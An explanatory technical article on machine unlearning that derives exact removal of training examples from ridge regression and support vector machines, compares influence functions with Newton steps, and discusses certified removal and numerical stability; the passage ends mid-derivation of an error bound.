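# Removing training examples without retraining: exact updates in convex models and their limits in deep networks

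## What it means to remove a training example

Machine unlearning is the problem of removing the effect of chosen training examples from a trained model without retraining it. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015 and set a strict standard. As *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) restates it, the updated model must have the same distribution as one retrained from scratch without the removed data.

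Much of the early pressure to remove training examples came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, but a company that deletes a customer's record may still be running a model trained on it. *Remember What You Want to Forget*, by Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, cites a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete both former users' data and the models derived from it. Retraining without the deleted data would remove its influence, but for a modern model this can take weeks and cost millions. Developers also have reasons unrelated to privacy to remove examples, which may be mislabelled, planted as an attack, or show unwanted behaviour.

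### Training as a search for the lowest point

A model has parameters θ, a list of numbers. For each training example *i*, a loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how badly the model does on that example. Training looks for the parameters that make the sum of the losses small, usually with a penalty that keeps the parameters from growing:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) write the objective this way in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The objective gives ridge regression when ℓᵢ is the squared error of a linear prediction, and penalised logistic regression when ℓᵢ is the logistic loss, which suits a linear model that outputs the probability of a class.

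The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of the loss's slopes, one per parameter, and every slope is zero at the lowest point. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. It measures curvature, which is how fast the slopes change as θ moves. A loss is strongly convex if its curvature is at least a fixed number μ > 0 in every direction at every θ. When each ℓᵢ is convex, meaning its curvature is never negative, the penalty is enough to make L strongly convex with μ = λ.

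Strong convexity has two consequences that are important for removal. The lecture notes *Lecture 5 convex minima* prove that, under strong convexity, a point with zero gradient is the unique global minimiser. An inequality in another set of notes, *Strong Convexity*, implies that the distance from any θ to that minimiser is at most ‖∇L(θ)‖/μ. We can therefore bound this distance by computing a gradient, without knowing where the minimiser is.

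The convex loss θ² has second derivative 2 everywhere and zero slope only at its minimum, θ = 0. The loss (θ² − 1)² has two minima, at −1 and 1, and a local maximum between them at 0. Its slope is zero at all three points, and its second derivative is 8 at each minimum and −4 at the maximum. Gradient descent with small steps reaches 1 if it starts at 0.5 and −1 if it starts at −0.5. A zero gradient therefore isn't enough to determine which minimum you have reached, or whether you are at a minimum at all. Deep networks have non-convex losses like this one, in millions or billions of dimensions.

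### The forget set and the retrained model

A removal request splits the training data into the forget set *F*, which holds the examples to remove, and the retain set *R*, which holds the rest. The retained loss, L_R, is the training loss with its penalty, summed over *R* only. The retrained model, which the same training procedure would produce from *R* alone, is the reference for judging removal.

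If the loss is strongly convex and minimised exactly, retraining always gives the same model, θ_R. For a deep network, the retrained model depends on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) therefore consider the distribution of retrained models across random seeds, and ask whether the updated models follow the same distribution.

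For example, suppose we fit a single number θ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, with loss ½(θ − z)² on each number *z* and no penalty. The best θ is the mean, 4. If we remove the 10 and retrain, we get the mean of the rest, 2. We can get the same result without looking at the other three numbers again by subtracting the deleted number's share from the old mean and rescaling: (4/3) × (4 − 10/4) = 2. Sekhari and colleagues use this update as their toy case of exact removal.

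A model retrained without the forget set may still perform well on it. For example, a model retrained without one photograph of a cat will still recognise the cat in it after training on thousands of others. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object to language-model research that counts a failure to answer as successful forgetting, since a model that refuses every question can score perfectly while behaving nothing like the retrained model. Their example is a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems. Blocking the original questions is little evidence of forgetting if the model keeps the general skill it learned from those solutions. It should keep that skill only if a model retrained without the solutions would also have it.

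### Two update formulas

Write θ̂ for the trained parameters and g_F for the gradient of the forget set's losses at θ̂, that is, the sum of ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) over *F*. Two formulas estimate the retrained model from θ̂:

$$\text{Influence function:}\quad \theta_{\mathrm{IF}}=\hat\theta+H^{-1}g_F,\qquad H=\sum_{i\in F\cup R}\nabla^2\ell_i(\hat\theta)+\lambda I$$

$$\text{Newton step:}\quad \theta_{\mathrm{NS}}=\hat\theta+H_R^{-1}g_F,\qquad H_R=\sum_{i\in R}\nabla^2\ell_i(\hat\theta)+\lambda I$$

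The influence function and the Newton step differ only in which Hessian they invert. The influence function uses the Hessian of the full training loss, which includes the forget set, and the Newton step uses the Hessian of the retained loss.

In the averaging example, g_F = 4 − 10 = −6, and each number contributes a curvature of 1, so H = 4 and H_R = 3. The influence function gives 4 − 6/4 = 2.5, which is three quarters of the way from 4 to the correct value, 2. The Newton step gives 4 − 6/3 = 2. It is exact here because it moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the retained loss, which is already quadratic. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) note in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that the step is exact for any quadratic loss.

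The less accurate formula is useful mostly because it takes less computation. The inverse of H can be computed once and reused for every forget set, whereas H_R changes with each request. (For linear models, the Sherman-Morrison identity makes the inverse quick to update when the forget set is small.) Influence functions come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and the Newton step goes back to Pregibon's 1981 work on diagnostics for logistic regression. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) did much to bring influence functions into machine learning. It assumes that the Hessian has positive curvature in every direction, which may not be true of a deep network.

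*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) can mislead readers in two ways. The paper describes its update as "also known as the influence function", but the update inverts the Hessian of the loss on the retained examples, which makes it a Newton step. The penalty also grows with the number of examples, so deleting a record deletes its share of the penalty, and the update formula has an extra term λθ̂ for each removed record.

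### Three standards of success

Under **exact equality**, Cao and Yang's standard, the updated model has the same distribution as the retrained one. If training is deterministic, the two models have identical parameters. The averaging update meets this standard. Triantafillou and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the only known way to meet it for non-convex models is to retrain all or part of the model from scratch.

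**Closeness within a bound** requires ‖θ′ − θ_R‖ ≤ τ, where θ′ is the updated model, θ_R is the retrained model, and τ is a tolerance fixed in advance. Yoon and colleagues also allow other distances, including distances between outputs, as long as the comparison is with the retrained model. If the retained loss is μ-strongly convex, ‖θ′ − θ_R‖ is at most the length of the gradient residual (the gradient of the retained loss at θ′) divided by μ, so the distance can be bounded without retraining.

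**Certified removal** is a statement about probabilities. Guo and colleagues consider a randomised training procedure and a removal procedure. They call the removal (ε, δ)-certified if, for every dataset, every removed record and every set *T* of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{updated model}\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained model}\in T]+\delta$$

and the same holds with the two models swapped. The number ε limits how much likelier any outcome can be under one procedure than under the other, and δ is a small allowance for that limit to fail. With ε = δ = 0 the definition collapses into exact equality.

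Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, values that Guo and colleagues use in some of their experiments. An investigator receives a model and must decide whether it was ever trained on a certain record. She flags the models in a set *T*. If she wrongly flags 5% of the models never trained on the record, she can correctly flag at most 2.718 × 5% + 0.01%, or about 13.6%, of the models that were trained on it and then had it removed. She misses at least 86% of them, whatever test she uses and however much computing power she has. At ε = 0.1 she can correctly flag at most 5.5%, hardly better than flagging at random. At ε = 5 the two inequalities together allow her to flag 99% correctly, so a certificate with a large ε may guarantee very little.

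*That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) states the same upper bound for differential privacy, the older guarantee from which Guo and colleagues took their inequality. Differential privacy compares training with a record to training without it, and involves no removal step. A differentially private model therefore satisfies certified removal of a single record without any update, although Guo and colleagues note that most such models lose much of their accuracy.

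A small τ does not guarantee what a certificate does, as a counterexample from Guo and colleagues shows. In their dataset, record *i* has the label *i* and an input with a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere. A penalised linear regression gives weight *i* a non-zero value if record *i* was in the data, and exactly zero otherwise. If an approximate method deletes record 3 but leaves the third weight at 0.001, the updated model is within 0.001 of the retrained one, and its predictions are nearly identical. But anyone who reads the weights can see that the third is not zero and infer that record 3 was in the data.

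If training and removal are both deterministic, an update that misses the retrained model by any amount fails the definition. When *T* contains only the updated model, the left side of the inequality is 1 and the right side is δ, so no ε satisfies it. Some randomness is therefore needed to mask the difference. Guo and colleagues add it during training, and the amount they add limits how many removals the model can support. Sekhari and colleagues use a variant of the definition that compares the removal procedure's output after deleting examples with its output after training without them and deleting nothing, so the original model does not need noise.

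### Privacy and harm removal need different things

Someone who asks for their medical record to be removed from a model wants nobody to be able to tell that the model was ever trained on it. This guarantee has to hold even if the adversary can read every weight, and for the most unusual record in the dataset as well as the typical one. It therefore requires exact equality with retraining, or a certificate with small ε and δ. The regression example shows why being close to the retrained model is not enough.

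Even exact equality gives limited protection. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that an observer who sees a sum before and after Alice's deletion can learn Alice's number by subtraction. A deletion can also expose other people's data. If a service publishes the median of an odd number of entries and Alice deletes one above it, the new median can be the next value down, which is somebody else's entry. They also construct a task that is safe to release once, but for which perfect retraining after a handful of deletions lets an attacker reconstruct almost the whole dataset. The certificate compares two models after deletion, so it does not cover an adversary who kept a copy from before.

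A developer removing harmful data wants the model to behave as if it had never trained on the bad examples, and usually does not care who knows that they were there. Closeness to the retrained model is therefore the right standard. For a linear model with input *x*, an update within τ of the retrained model gives a prediction within τ‖x‖ of the retrained prediction, so the leftover weight of 0.001 that was enough to defeat privacy is harmless here. Guo and colleagues say that closeness suffices for correcting mislabelled data. A certificate would also work. If *T* is the set of models that show the bad behaviour, and 1% of retrained models are in *T*, then at most about 2.7% of updated models can be at ε = 1. But the certificate requires adding noise to hide that the examples were used, which the developer usually does not need.

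The choice of reference makes harm removal hard. A person who asks for deletion names their own records, but a developer who discovers poisoned data will probably find only some of it. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that the retain set then still contains the rest. Retraining on that set reproduces the harm, and so does any update that imitates retraining perfectly.

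Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose separate names for the two goals. "Untraining" aims for the model we would get by retraining without a given forget set, while "unlearning" aims for the model we would get by retraining without any example of the behaviour, listed or not. They add that a standard privacy check, which tests whether the forget set's records are still detectable, is the wrong check for a dangerous behaviour, because a model can pass it and still have learned the behaviour from other examples. The influence function and the Newton step both do untraining, so how well they remove a harmful behaviour depends on how completely the forget set covers the examples of it.

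Training examples can be removed exactly from a ridge regression model without retraining. For other strongly convex models, one Newton step removes them to within a provable error, and added noise can turn that bound into a certificate of removal. For deep networks, neither update is guaranteed in general to produce a model close to the retrained one.

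## Exact removal from least-squares and ridge regression

In ridge regression, the loss on the remaining examples is quadratic, so one Newton step gives exactly the model that retraining would produce. Matrix formulas from the 1940s and 1950s reduce the computation this step needs by updating the old inverse Hessian instead of computing a new one for every deletion request.

Write xᵢ for the input of example *i*, a vector of *d* numbers, and yᵢ for its label. With squared error, the training loss becomes

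$$L(\theta)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i^\top\theta-y_i)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

Setting its gradient to zero gives a system of linear equations for the trained parameters:

$$H\hat\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_iy_i,\qquad H=\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_ix_i^\top+\lambda I$$

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. For now, we assume that λ is fixed and does not depend on the number of examples.

### Removing one example

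Deleting an example (x, y) changes the Hessian from H to H − xxᵀ. The matrix xxᵀ maps every vector to a multiple of x, so the change has rank one, which is why correcting for the deletion takes little computation.

Suppose we already have H⁻¹ and want to solve (H − xxᵀ)v = b for some vector b. Moving the second term to the right gives Hv = b + x(xᵀv). The only unknown on the right is the single number s = xᵀv. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives v = H⁻¹b + sH⁻¹x, and multiplying that by xᵀ gives an equation for s alone:

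$$s=x^\top H^{-1}b+s\,h,\qquad h=x^\top H^{-1}x$$

So s = xᵀH⁻¹b/(1 − h). Putting this back into the expression for v, for any b, gives the Sherman-Morrison formula for a deletion:

$$(H-xx^\top)^{-1}=H^{-1}+\frac{H^{-1}xx^\top H^{-1}}{1-h}$$

To get the retrained parameters, let r = xᵀθ̂ − y be the residual, the old model's prediction minus the label. The gradient of the deleted example's loss is g_F = xr, and the formula gives (H − xxᵀ)⁻¹x = H⁻¹x/(1 − h). The Newton step then becomes

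$$\theta_R=\hat\theta+\frac{r}{1-h}\,H^{-1}x$$

The influence function gives the same expression without the division by 1 − h. For a single deletion, it therefore moves the parameters in exactly the right direction, but only a fraction 1 − h of the way. In the averaging example of the previous section, each of the four numbers has h = 1/4, so the influence function moved the average three quarters of the way from 4 to 2.

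Multiplying the update by xᵀ and subtracting y gives the retrained model's residual on the deleted example:

$$r_{\text{retrained}}=r+\frac{h\,r}{1-h}=\frac{r}{1-h}$$

This is the leave-one-out residual, a model's error on an example left out of its training data. We can compute it for every example in the dataset from a single fit.

### Leverage

The number h is the example's leverage. If we raise the label y by 1 and refit, the model's prediction at x rises by h. An example with leverage 0 has no effect on its own prediction, and one with leverage close to 1 almost determines it. Leverage depends on the inputs and the penalty, not on the labels.

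Leverage is always below 1 if λ > 0. To see why, let t = xᵀ(H − xxᵀ)⁻¹x, which measures how weakly the retained data and the penalty constrain the model in the direction of x. The Sherman-Morrison formula gives h = t/(1 + t). Since the retained Hessian has curvature of at least λ in every direction, t is at most ‖x‖²/λ, and so

$$1-h\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\|x\|^2}$$

The leverages of all the training examples add up to at most *d*, the number of parameters. With a million examples and a thousand parameters, the average leverage is at most 0.001, so for the removal of a single typical example, the influence function gives at least about 99.9% of the exact correction.

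The influence function takes less computation than the exact update, but it is least accurate when the deleted record is the most unusual one in the dataset. In the counterexample dataset of Guo and colleagues, described earlier, every record has its own input coordinate. With λ = 0.01, each record has leverage 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The exact update sets the deleted record's weight to zero, as retraining would, while the influence function removes only about 1% of the weight.

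### A worked example

Take three training examples with inputs (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), labels 1, 1 and 5, and λ = 1. Then

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\frac18\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\-1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \sum_i x_iy_i=\begin{pmatrix}6\\6\end{pmatrix}$$

and the full fit is θ̂ = (1.5, 1.5). On the third example the model predicts 3 where the label is 5, so the residual is −2.

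To delete the third example, first compute H⁻¹x = (0.25, 0.25). Its leverage is the sum of these two entries, 0.5. The exact update is

$$\theta_R=(1.5,\,1.5)+\frac{-2}{1-0.5}\,(0.25,\,0.25)=(0.5,\,0.5)$$

Retraining gives the same result. The two remaining examples have Hessian 2I and right-hand side (1, 1), so the minimiser is (0.5, 0.5). The influence function gives (1.5, 1.5) − 2 × (0.25, 0.25) = (1, 1), which is only half the required change. The retrained model predicts 1 on the deleted example, so the residual there is −4, the old residual of −2 divided by 0.5.

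### Removing several examples

The same derivation works for *k* examples. Let X_F be the matrix whose *k* rows are the deleted inputs, and r_F the list of their old residuals. In place of the number h there is now a *k* × *k* matrix P = X_F H⁻¹ X_Fᵀ, with the individual leverages on its diagonal. The Woodbury formula for the new inverse is

$$(H-X_F^\top X_F)^{-1}=H^{-1}+H^{-1}X_F^\top(I-P)^{-1}X_FH^{-1}$$

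and the update and new residuals are

$$\theta_R=\hat\theta+H^{-1}X_F^\top(I-P)^{-1}r_F,\qquad r_{F,\text{retrained}}=(I-P)^{-1}r_F$$

Statisticians and numerical analysts call this a low-rank update, because it corrects the inverse in only as many directions as there are deleted examples.

The off-diagonal entries of P measure how much the deleted examples overlap, and ignoring them can cause large errors. Suppose we delete both the second and third examples above. Retraining on the first alone gives (0.5, 0), as does the Woodbury update. If we instead compute the exact single-example correction for each and add the two, we get (0.4, 0.8), with a large error in the second parameter, because each correction is computed with the other example still in the training set. Deleting the examples one at a time works if we update H⁻¹, the residuals and the leverages in between.

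The clearest case is a forget set of *m* identical copies of one example, each with leverage h, where the exact update divides by 1 − mh. For a hundred copies with leverage 0.005 each, the influence function makes only half the correction needed to remove them all, though it is nearly exact for removing just one. A batch of near-identical poisoned examples would behave similarly.

### Cost, and agreement with a fresh solve

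Solving from the raw data takes about nd² operations to build the Hessian and d³ to invert it. If the developer has stored the sums H and Σxᵢyᵢ, deleting an example means subtracting its terms from each, which leaves only the d³ inversion. Updating a stored inverse takes even fewer operations, a number proportional to d² according to Statlect's *Matrix inversion lemmas*. Removing *k* examples together takes roughly kd² operations while *k* is smaller than *d*. Once *k* gets close to *d*, the update takes about as many operations as solving again from the stored sums.

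The update uses the retained examples only through H⁻¹ and θ̂. It requires enough memory to store the d² entries of H⁻¹, which is about 150,000 numbers for a model with 384 inputs. A model with a million inputs would require a trillion numbers, or 8 terabytes in standard double precision, and the method becomes impractical well before that size.

*Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on ridge regression trained on sentence embeddings from a network with fixed weights. The updated coefficients agreed with those solved from rebuilt sums to within 1.11 × 10⁻¹² on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, and to within 1.10 × 10⁻¹³ on SST-2, which labels film reviews as positive or negative. Double-precision arithmetic rounds each number with a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁶, so these differences are accumulated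 rounding errors, too small to affect any prediction that matters.

The two sets of parameters are still not strictly identical, because removal from ridge regression is exact mathematically but correct only up to rounding on a computer. By contrast, Tavory and colleagues' own method groups similar inputs into bins and stores only sums and counts for each bin. In their reported tests on nine datasets, its predictions after 100 deletions matched those from rebuilt statistics bit for bit.

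### Origins

These formulas came from work on matrix inverses in the 1940s and early 1950s, not from research on privacy. *What Is the Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury Formula?* (2020) traces the general low-rank version to Duncan in 1944 and notes that people have rediscovered it several times since. Sherman and Morrison's 1950 paper covered a change in one element of a matrix, Woodbury's report of the same year covered the general low-rank case, and Bartlett published the rank-one form used above in 1951. Hager's *Updating the Inverse of a Matrix* (1989) surveys the formula's history and its uses in statistics, networks, structural analysis and optimisation.

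Statisticians wanted leave-one-out residuals for two purposes. The first was to choose between models. In the early 1970s David Allen proposed the PRESS statistic (short for prediction sum of squares), which adds up the squared leave-one-out residuals over the whole dataset:

$$\text{PRESS}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{r_i}{1-h_i}\right)^2$$

In the worked example, the ordinary sum of squared residuals is 4.5 and PRESS is 17.28. The model fits the training points much better than it predicts them when each is left out.

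The other purpose was to find observations that distort a fit. Cook's distance, which R. Dennis Cook introduced in 1977, measures how far all the fitted values move when one example is left out. For ordinary least squares with *p* parameters and estimated noise variance s², it is

$$D_i=\frac{r_i^2\,h_i}{p\,s^2\,(1-h_i)^2}$$

An example needs both a sizeable residual and some leverage to score highly. An outlier in the middle of the data has a large residual but may hardly move the fit. Deleting a remote point changes nothing if the point lies on the fitted line, even though its leverage is high. Cook wanted to find the data points an analyst should look at again, and a developer searching for mislabelled examples has a quite similar aim.

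### When the penalty grows with the dataset

The derivation so far assumed a fixed penalty. Many objectives instead multiply the penalty by the number of examples, as Guo and colleagues do, or equivalently average the losses and leave the penalty alone. The two versions produce different models after an example is removed. This is easy to overlook because we can choose λ so that they produce the same model on the original dataset.

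With penalty (nλ/2)‖θ‖², the Hessian is H = XᵀX + nλI, where X is the matrix of all the inputs. Deleting one example gives

$$H_R=H-xx^\top-\lambda I$$

The last term changes the curvature in every direction, so the total change is no longer low-rank, and applying the Sherman-Morrison formula to H gives the wrong answer. Guo and colleagues' Newton step, with its extra term λθ̂, is still exact if we invert H_R directly.

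Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, derive a version of the shortcut that works. They needed exact retraining errors as a baseline for judging other removal methods. Their idea is to change the penalty first and delete the example second. They define an adjusted fit ψ, which uses all *n* examples but the penalty that belongs to *n* − 1:

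$$M=X^\top X+(n-1)\lambda I,\qquad \psi=M^{-1}X^\top y$$

Now the retained Hessian is M − xxᵀ, a rank-one change again. With adjusted leverage h = xᵀM⁻¹x and adjusted residual e = xᵀψ − y, the earlier results carry over:

$$\theta_R=\psi+\frac{e}{1-h}M^{-1}x,\qquad r_{\text{retrained}}=\frac{e}{1-h}$$

Polat and colleagues also formalize these ridge identities in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

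With λ = 1/3 in the worked example, the total penalty for three examples is 1 and the full fit is (1.5, 1.5), as before. Deleting the third example reduces the total penalty to 2/3, and retraining gives (0.6, 0.6), whereas the unadjusted formula still gives (0.5, 0.5). In the adjusted version, ψ is about (1.636, 1.636), the adjusted leverage is 6/11 and the adjusted residual is −19/11. The retrained residual is then −3.8, and the update gives (0.6, 0.6), the same as retraining.

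Polat and colleagues split the change in the prediction on the deleted example into a part for each cause:

$$x^\top(\theta_R-\hat\theta)=\underbrace{\lambda\,x^\top M^{-1}\hat\theta}_{\text{smaller penalty}}+\underbrace{\frac{h\,e}{1-h}}_{\text{deleted example}}$$

In the example, the prediction falls from 3 to 1.2. The smaller penalty raises it by 0.27 and the deletion lowers it by 2.07.

Ignoring the change in the penalty when *n* becomes *n* − 1 can cause an error comparable to the correction itself, however large the dataset. The change is very small in a large dataset, but the effect of deleting one example also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*.

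Repeated deletions are harder to handle under this kind of penalty because each one requires an inverse with a different multiple of the identity. One option is to solve again from the stored sums each time. Another is to use an eigendecomposition of the original XᵀX, which makes the penalty easy to change, and then apply a Woodbury correction for all the examples deleted so far. A developer who expects deletion requests would do better to avoid the problem by fixing the total penalty at the start.

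### What counts as the trained model

Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) point out in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* that the closed-form update is valid only when it starts from θ̂, the exact minimiser of the training loss, and that gradient-based training does not normally reach θ̂.

Stopping early can hurt more than one might expect. If the starting parameters miss the minimiser by a vector *a*, the updated parameters miss the retrained model by

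$$a+\frac{x^\top a}{1-h}H^{-1}x$$

Along the direction H⁻¹x, this multiplies the original error by 1/(1 − h). Suppose training in the worked example (with the fixed penalty) had stopped at (1.4, 1.4), an error of 0.1 in each parameter. The formula would then give (0.3, 0.3) instead of (0.5, 0.5), doubling the error. A Newton step avoids this problem if it uses the full gradient of the retained loss instead of assuming that the full-data gradient was zero. Because the loss is quadratic, that step reaches (0.5, 0.5) from any starting point.

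Preprocessing can also retain information about a deleted example. If a developer standardises the inputs with averages over the whole dataset, those averages still include the example. Polat and colleagues keep the standardisation and random features fixed when they retrain the model for comparison, and they state that the deleted record's contribution to the preprocessing therefore remains. The formula is exact for the last stage of training if the earlier stages stay fixed. A penalty strength can also retain information about the deleted example if the developer chose it by testing on data that included that example.

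### When the formula fails

If λ = 0 and an example has leverage 1, the formula divides by zero. This happens when the deleted input is not a linear combination of the retained inputs, for example when it is the only document containing a particular word. An unpenalised model fits such an example perfectly, so the residual is also zero and the update is 0/0. Retraining has no unique solution either, because the retained data leave one combination of the parameters undetermined.

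When there are more parameters than examples and no penalty, H has no inverse even before any deletion, because its rank is at most *n*, which is less than *d*. Infinitely many parameter settings then fit the training data equally well, so defining the retrained model requires a rule for choosing one, such as taking the solution with the smallest norm.

Any positive penalty restores a unique solution, but a tiny one makes the arithmetic delicate. Both the residual and 1 − h become very small, and the update depends on their ratio. If 1 − h is 10⁻⁸, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ in h becomes a relative error of 10⁻⁸ in the update. When there are fewer examples than parameters, it is better to work with the *n* × *n* matrix G = XXᵀ + λI. The leave-one-out residual is then

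$$r_{\text{retrained}}=-\frac{(G^{-1}y)_i}{(G^{-1})_{ii}}$$

Here the small factor λ has cancelled from the top and bottom, so there is no need to subtract h from 1.

Rounding errors can be large even when leverage is moderate. *Instability of the Sherman-Morrison formula and stabilization by iterative refinement* (Hashemi and Nakatsukasa, 2025) studies the formula for solving a changed system of equations when the original matrix is ill-conditioned, meaning that small changes to the equations can change the solution greatly. The formula finds the new solution by subtracting one vector from another. If both vectors are much larger than their difference, their rounding errors are large relative to the result. Most earlier work had focused on a different problem, a small 1 − h.

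They propose fixing this with iterative refinement, which substitutes the computed solution back into the equations, measures how far it is from satisfying them, solves for a correction with the same formula, and adds it to the solution. One round doubles the computation. Refinement eventually worked in all their experiments, but they have no proof that it always does.

Numerical analysts distinguish forward error from backward error. The forward error is the distance between the computed solution and the true one, which for a deletion is the retrained model. The backward error is how much the equations would have to change for the computed solution to satisfy them exactly. In ridge regression, it is the relative length of the gradient residual.

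Reducing the backward error may barely change the forward error. *Error bounds for the Sherman-Morrison formula and its modification with improved stability* (Hashemi and Nakatsukasa, 2026) reports a very ill-conditioned test with 4,000 unknowns, in which the standard formula had a backward error of 3.7 × 10⁻⁹. A modified version, which solves three systems instead of two, reduced it to 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁸, but the relative forward errors were almost the same, at 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ and 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. A developer who checks removal by the gradient residual would have seen a large improvement, even though the result would have been almost no closer to the retrained model.

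For several deletions at once, Ma, Boutsikas and colleagues (2025) bound the forward and backward errors in the computed inverse in *A Note on the Stability of the Sherman-Morrison-Woodbury Formula*. The backward error depends mainly on the accuracy of the original inverse, and the forward error depends mainly on the accuracy of the small *k* × *k* inverse. They advise deciding which error matters before choosing which inverse to compute more accurately.

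Ridge deletions are probably an easier case than these tests suggest. Hashemi and Nakatsukasa tested random changes to random matrices, whereas in a deletion H is symmetric with positive curvature and the change only subtracts from it. This limits the intermediate vector to about √κ times the size of the solution, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature in H. For a general matrix, the factor can be as large as κ. The ridge penalty also keeps κ down. Tavory and colleagues measured agreement to twelve decimal places, which is consistent with this, although two datasets are too few to rule out problems elsewhere. After many deletions, it is sensible to recompute the inverse from the stored sums to clear the accumulated rounding errors.

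### Support vector machines

Exact removal is also possible without a quadratic loss. A support vector machine is a classifier whose loss on an example is zero if the model classifies it correctly by at least a set margin, and otherwise grows linearly with the shortfall. The training problem is convex, but the loss has a kink at the margin, where it has no second derivative. In *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (2000), Cauwenberghs and Poggio gave an exact method for removing examples from a trained support vector machine. They called this decremental "unlearning", fifteen years before Cao and Yang's paper.

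The trained classifier is a weighted sum over the training examples, with coefficients between 0 and a cap *C*. Under the Kuhn-Tucker conditions, at the optimum, examples beyond the margin have coefficient 0, examples short of it have coefficient *C*, and those exactly on it can have any value in between.

To remove an example, the algorithm lowers its coefficient to zero and adjusts the others so that the conditions continue to hold for the rest of the data. As long as no example moves from one group to another, the conditions are linear equations, and a stored matrix inverse gives the adjustments exactly. The algorithm computes how far it can lower the coefficient before some example changes group, and lowers it by that amount. It then reassigns that example, updates the inverse with a rank-one formula much like Sherman and Morrison's, and continues. Once the coefficient reaches zero, the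 remaining coefficients are those of a model retrained without the deleted example.

Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, penalty ½w² and *C* = 3. Example A has input 1, example B has input 0.5, and both have the label +1. The model predicts *wx*, and the margin is at *wx* = 1. Fitting both examples gives *w* = 1.5. A is beyond the margin and has coefficient 0, while B is short of it and has coefficient 3.

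Removing B means reducing its coefficient from 3 to 0. As the coefficient falls to 2, *w* falls from 1.5 to 1, where A reaches the margin and changes group. As B's coefficient then falls from 2 to 0, A's rises from 0 to 1 and keeps *w* at 1, which is the correct retrained value. A single Newton step from *w* = 1.5 would have given *w* = 0, because A contributes no gradient or curvature at the starting point.

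Cauwenberghs and Poggio wanted to estimate leave-one-out error. Their method did this in about the time of one further pass through the data, instead of one training run per example. It matched the results of standard solvers on datasets of up to several thousand examples. The stored inverse matrix grows with the square of the number of examples on the margin, which limits how far the method can scale.

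They also observe that an earlier approximation amounts to following only the first straight segment of the path, and that this is usually, but not always, satisfactory. The exact method works because the path has a finite number of straight segments. In logistic regression the curvature changes continuously as the parameters move, so the path has no straight segments, and a Newton step generally leaves some error.

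## How close one Newton step comes in other convex models

One Newton step removes examples exactly from ridge regression because squared error has the same curvature everywhere. Most other convex losses do not. In logistic regression, the model gives the label +1 a probability of σ(θᵀx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and each example contributes the following term to the Hessian:

$$\sigma(\theta^\top x)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\theta^\top x)\bigr)\,xx^\top$$

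The factor in front of xxᵀ is 0.25 when the model gives both classes equal probability, and about 0.01 when it gives one class a probability of 99%. Deleting an example changes θ, which changes the curvature of every retained example. The Newton step uses the curvature at the old parameters, so it usually does not exactly reach the retrained model.

In a logistic model with one parameter, no penalty, and the input 1 for every example, the fitted probability is the share of positive labels. With eight positive and two negative examples, this probability is 0.8, so θ̂ = ln 4, or 1.386. If we delete one negative example and retrain, the probability rises to 8/9 and the parameter to ln 8, or 2.079.

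The deleted example has gradient 0.8, and the nine retained examples have total curvature 9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.44, so the Newton step gives 1.386 + 0.8/1.44 = 1.942. The influence function divides by the curvature of all ten examples, 1.6, and gives 1.886. Both estimates are too low because the retained examples' curvature shrinks as the predicted probability rises from 0.8, falling from 1.44 to 0.99 over the Newton step. A second Newton step, with the curvature recomputed, gives 2.073 and reduces the error from 0.138 to 0.007.

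*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) credits Pregibon with observing in 1981 that a single Newton step is remarkably accurate for leaving one example out of a logistic regression. Proofs bounding its error came much later.

### A bound on the error

Guo and colleagues prove a bound for linear models with a convex loss and a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² per training example. Here *N* is the number of retained examples, and Δ = λθ̂ + ∇ℓ(θ̂) is the gradient of the deleted example's loss plus its penalty. The Newton step v = H_R⁻¹Δ gives the updated parameters θ′ = θ̂ + v. They aim to show that the gradient residual ∇L_R(θ′) is small.

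The first assumption is that training reached the exact minimiser. The gradient of the full loss at θ̂ is then zero, so without the deleted example's part it is

$$\nabla L_R(\hat\theta)=-\Delta$$

The Hessian is the rate at which the gradient changes. Assuming that the second derivatives are continuous, we can add up this change along the step:

$$\nabla L_R(\theta')=-\Delta+\int_0^1 H_R(\hat\theta+tv)\,v\,dt=\int_0^1\bigl[H_R(\hat\theta+tv)-H_R(\hat\theta)\bigr]v\,dt$$

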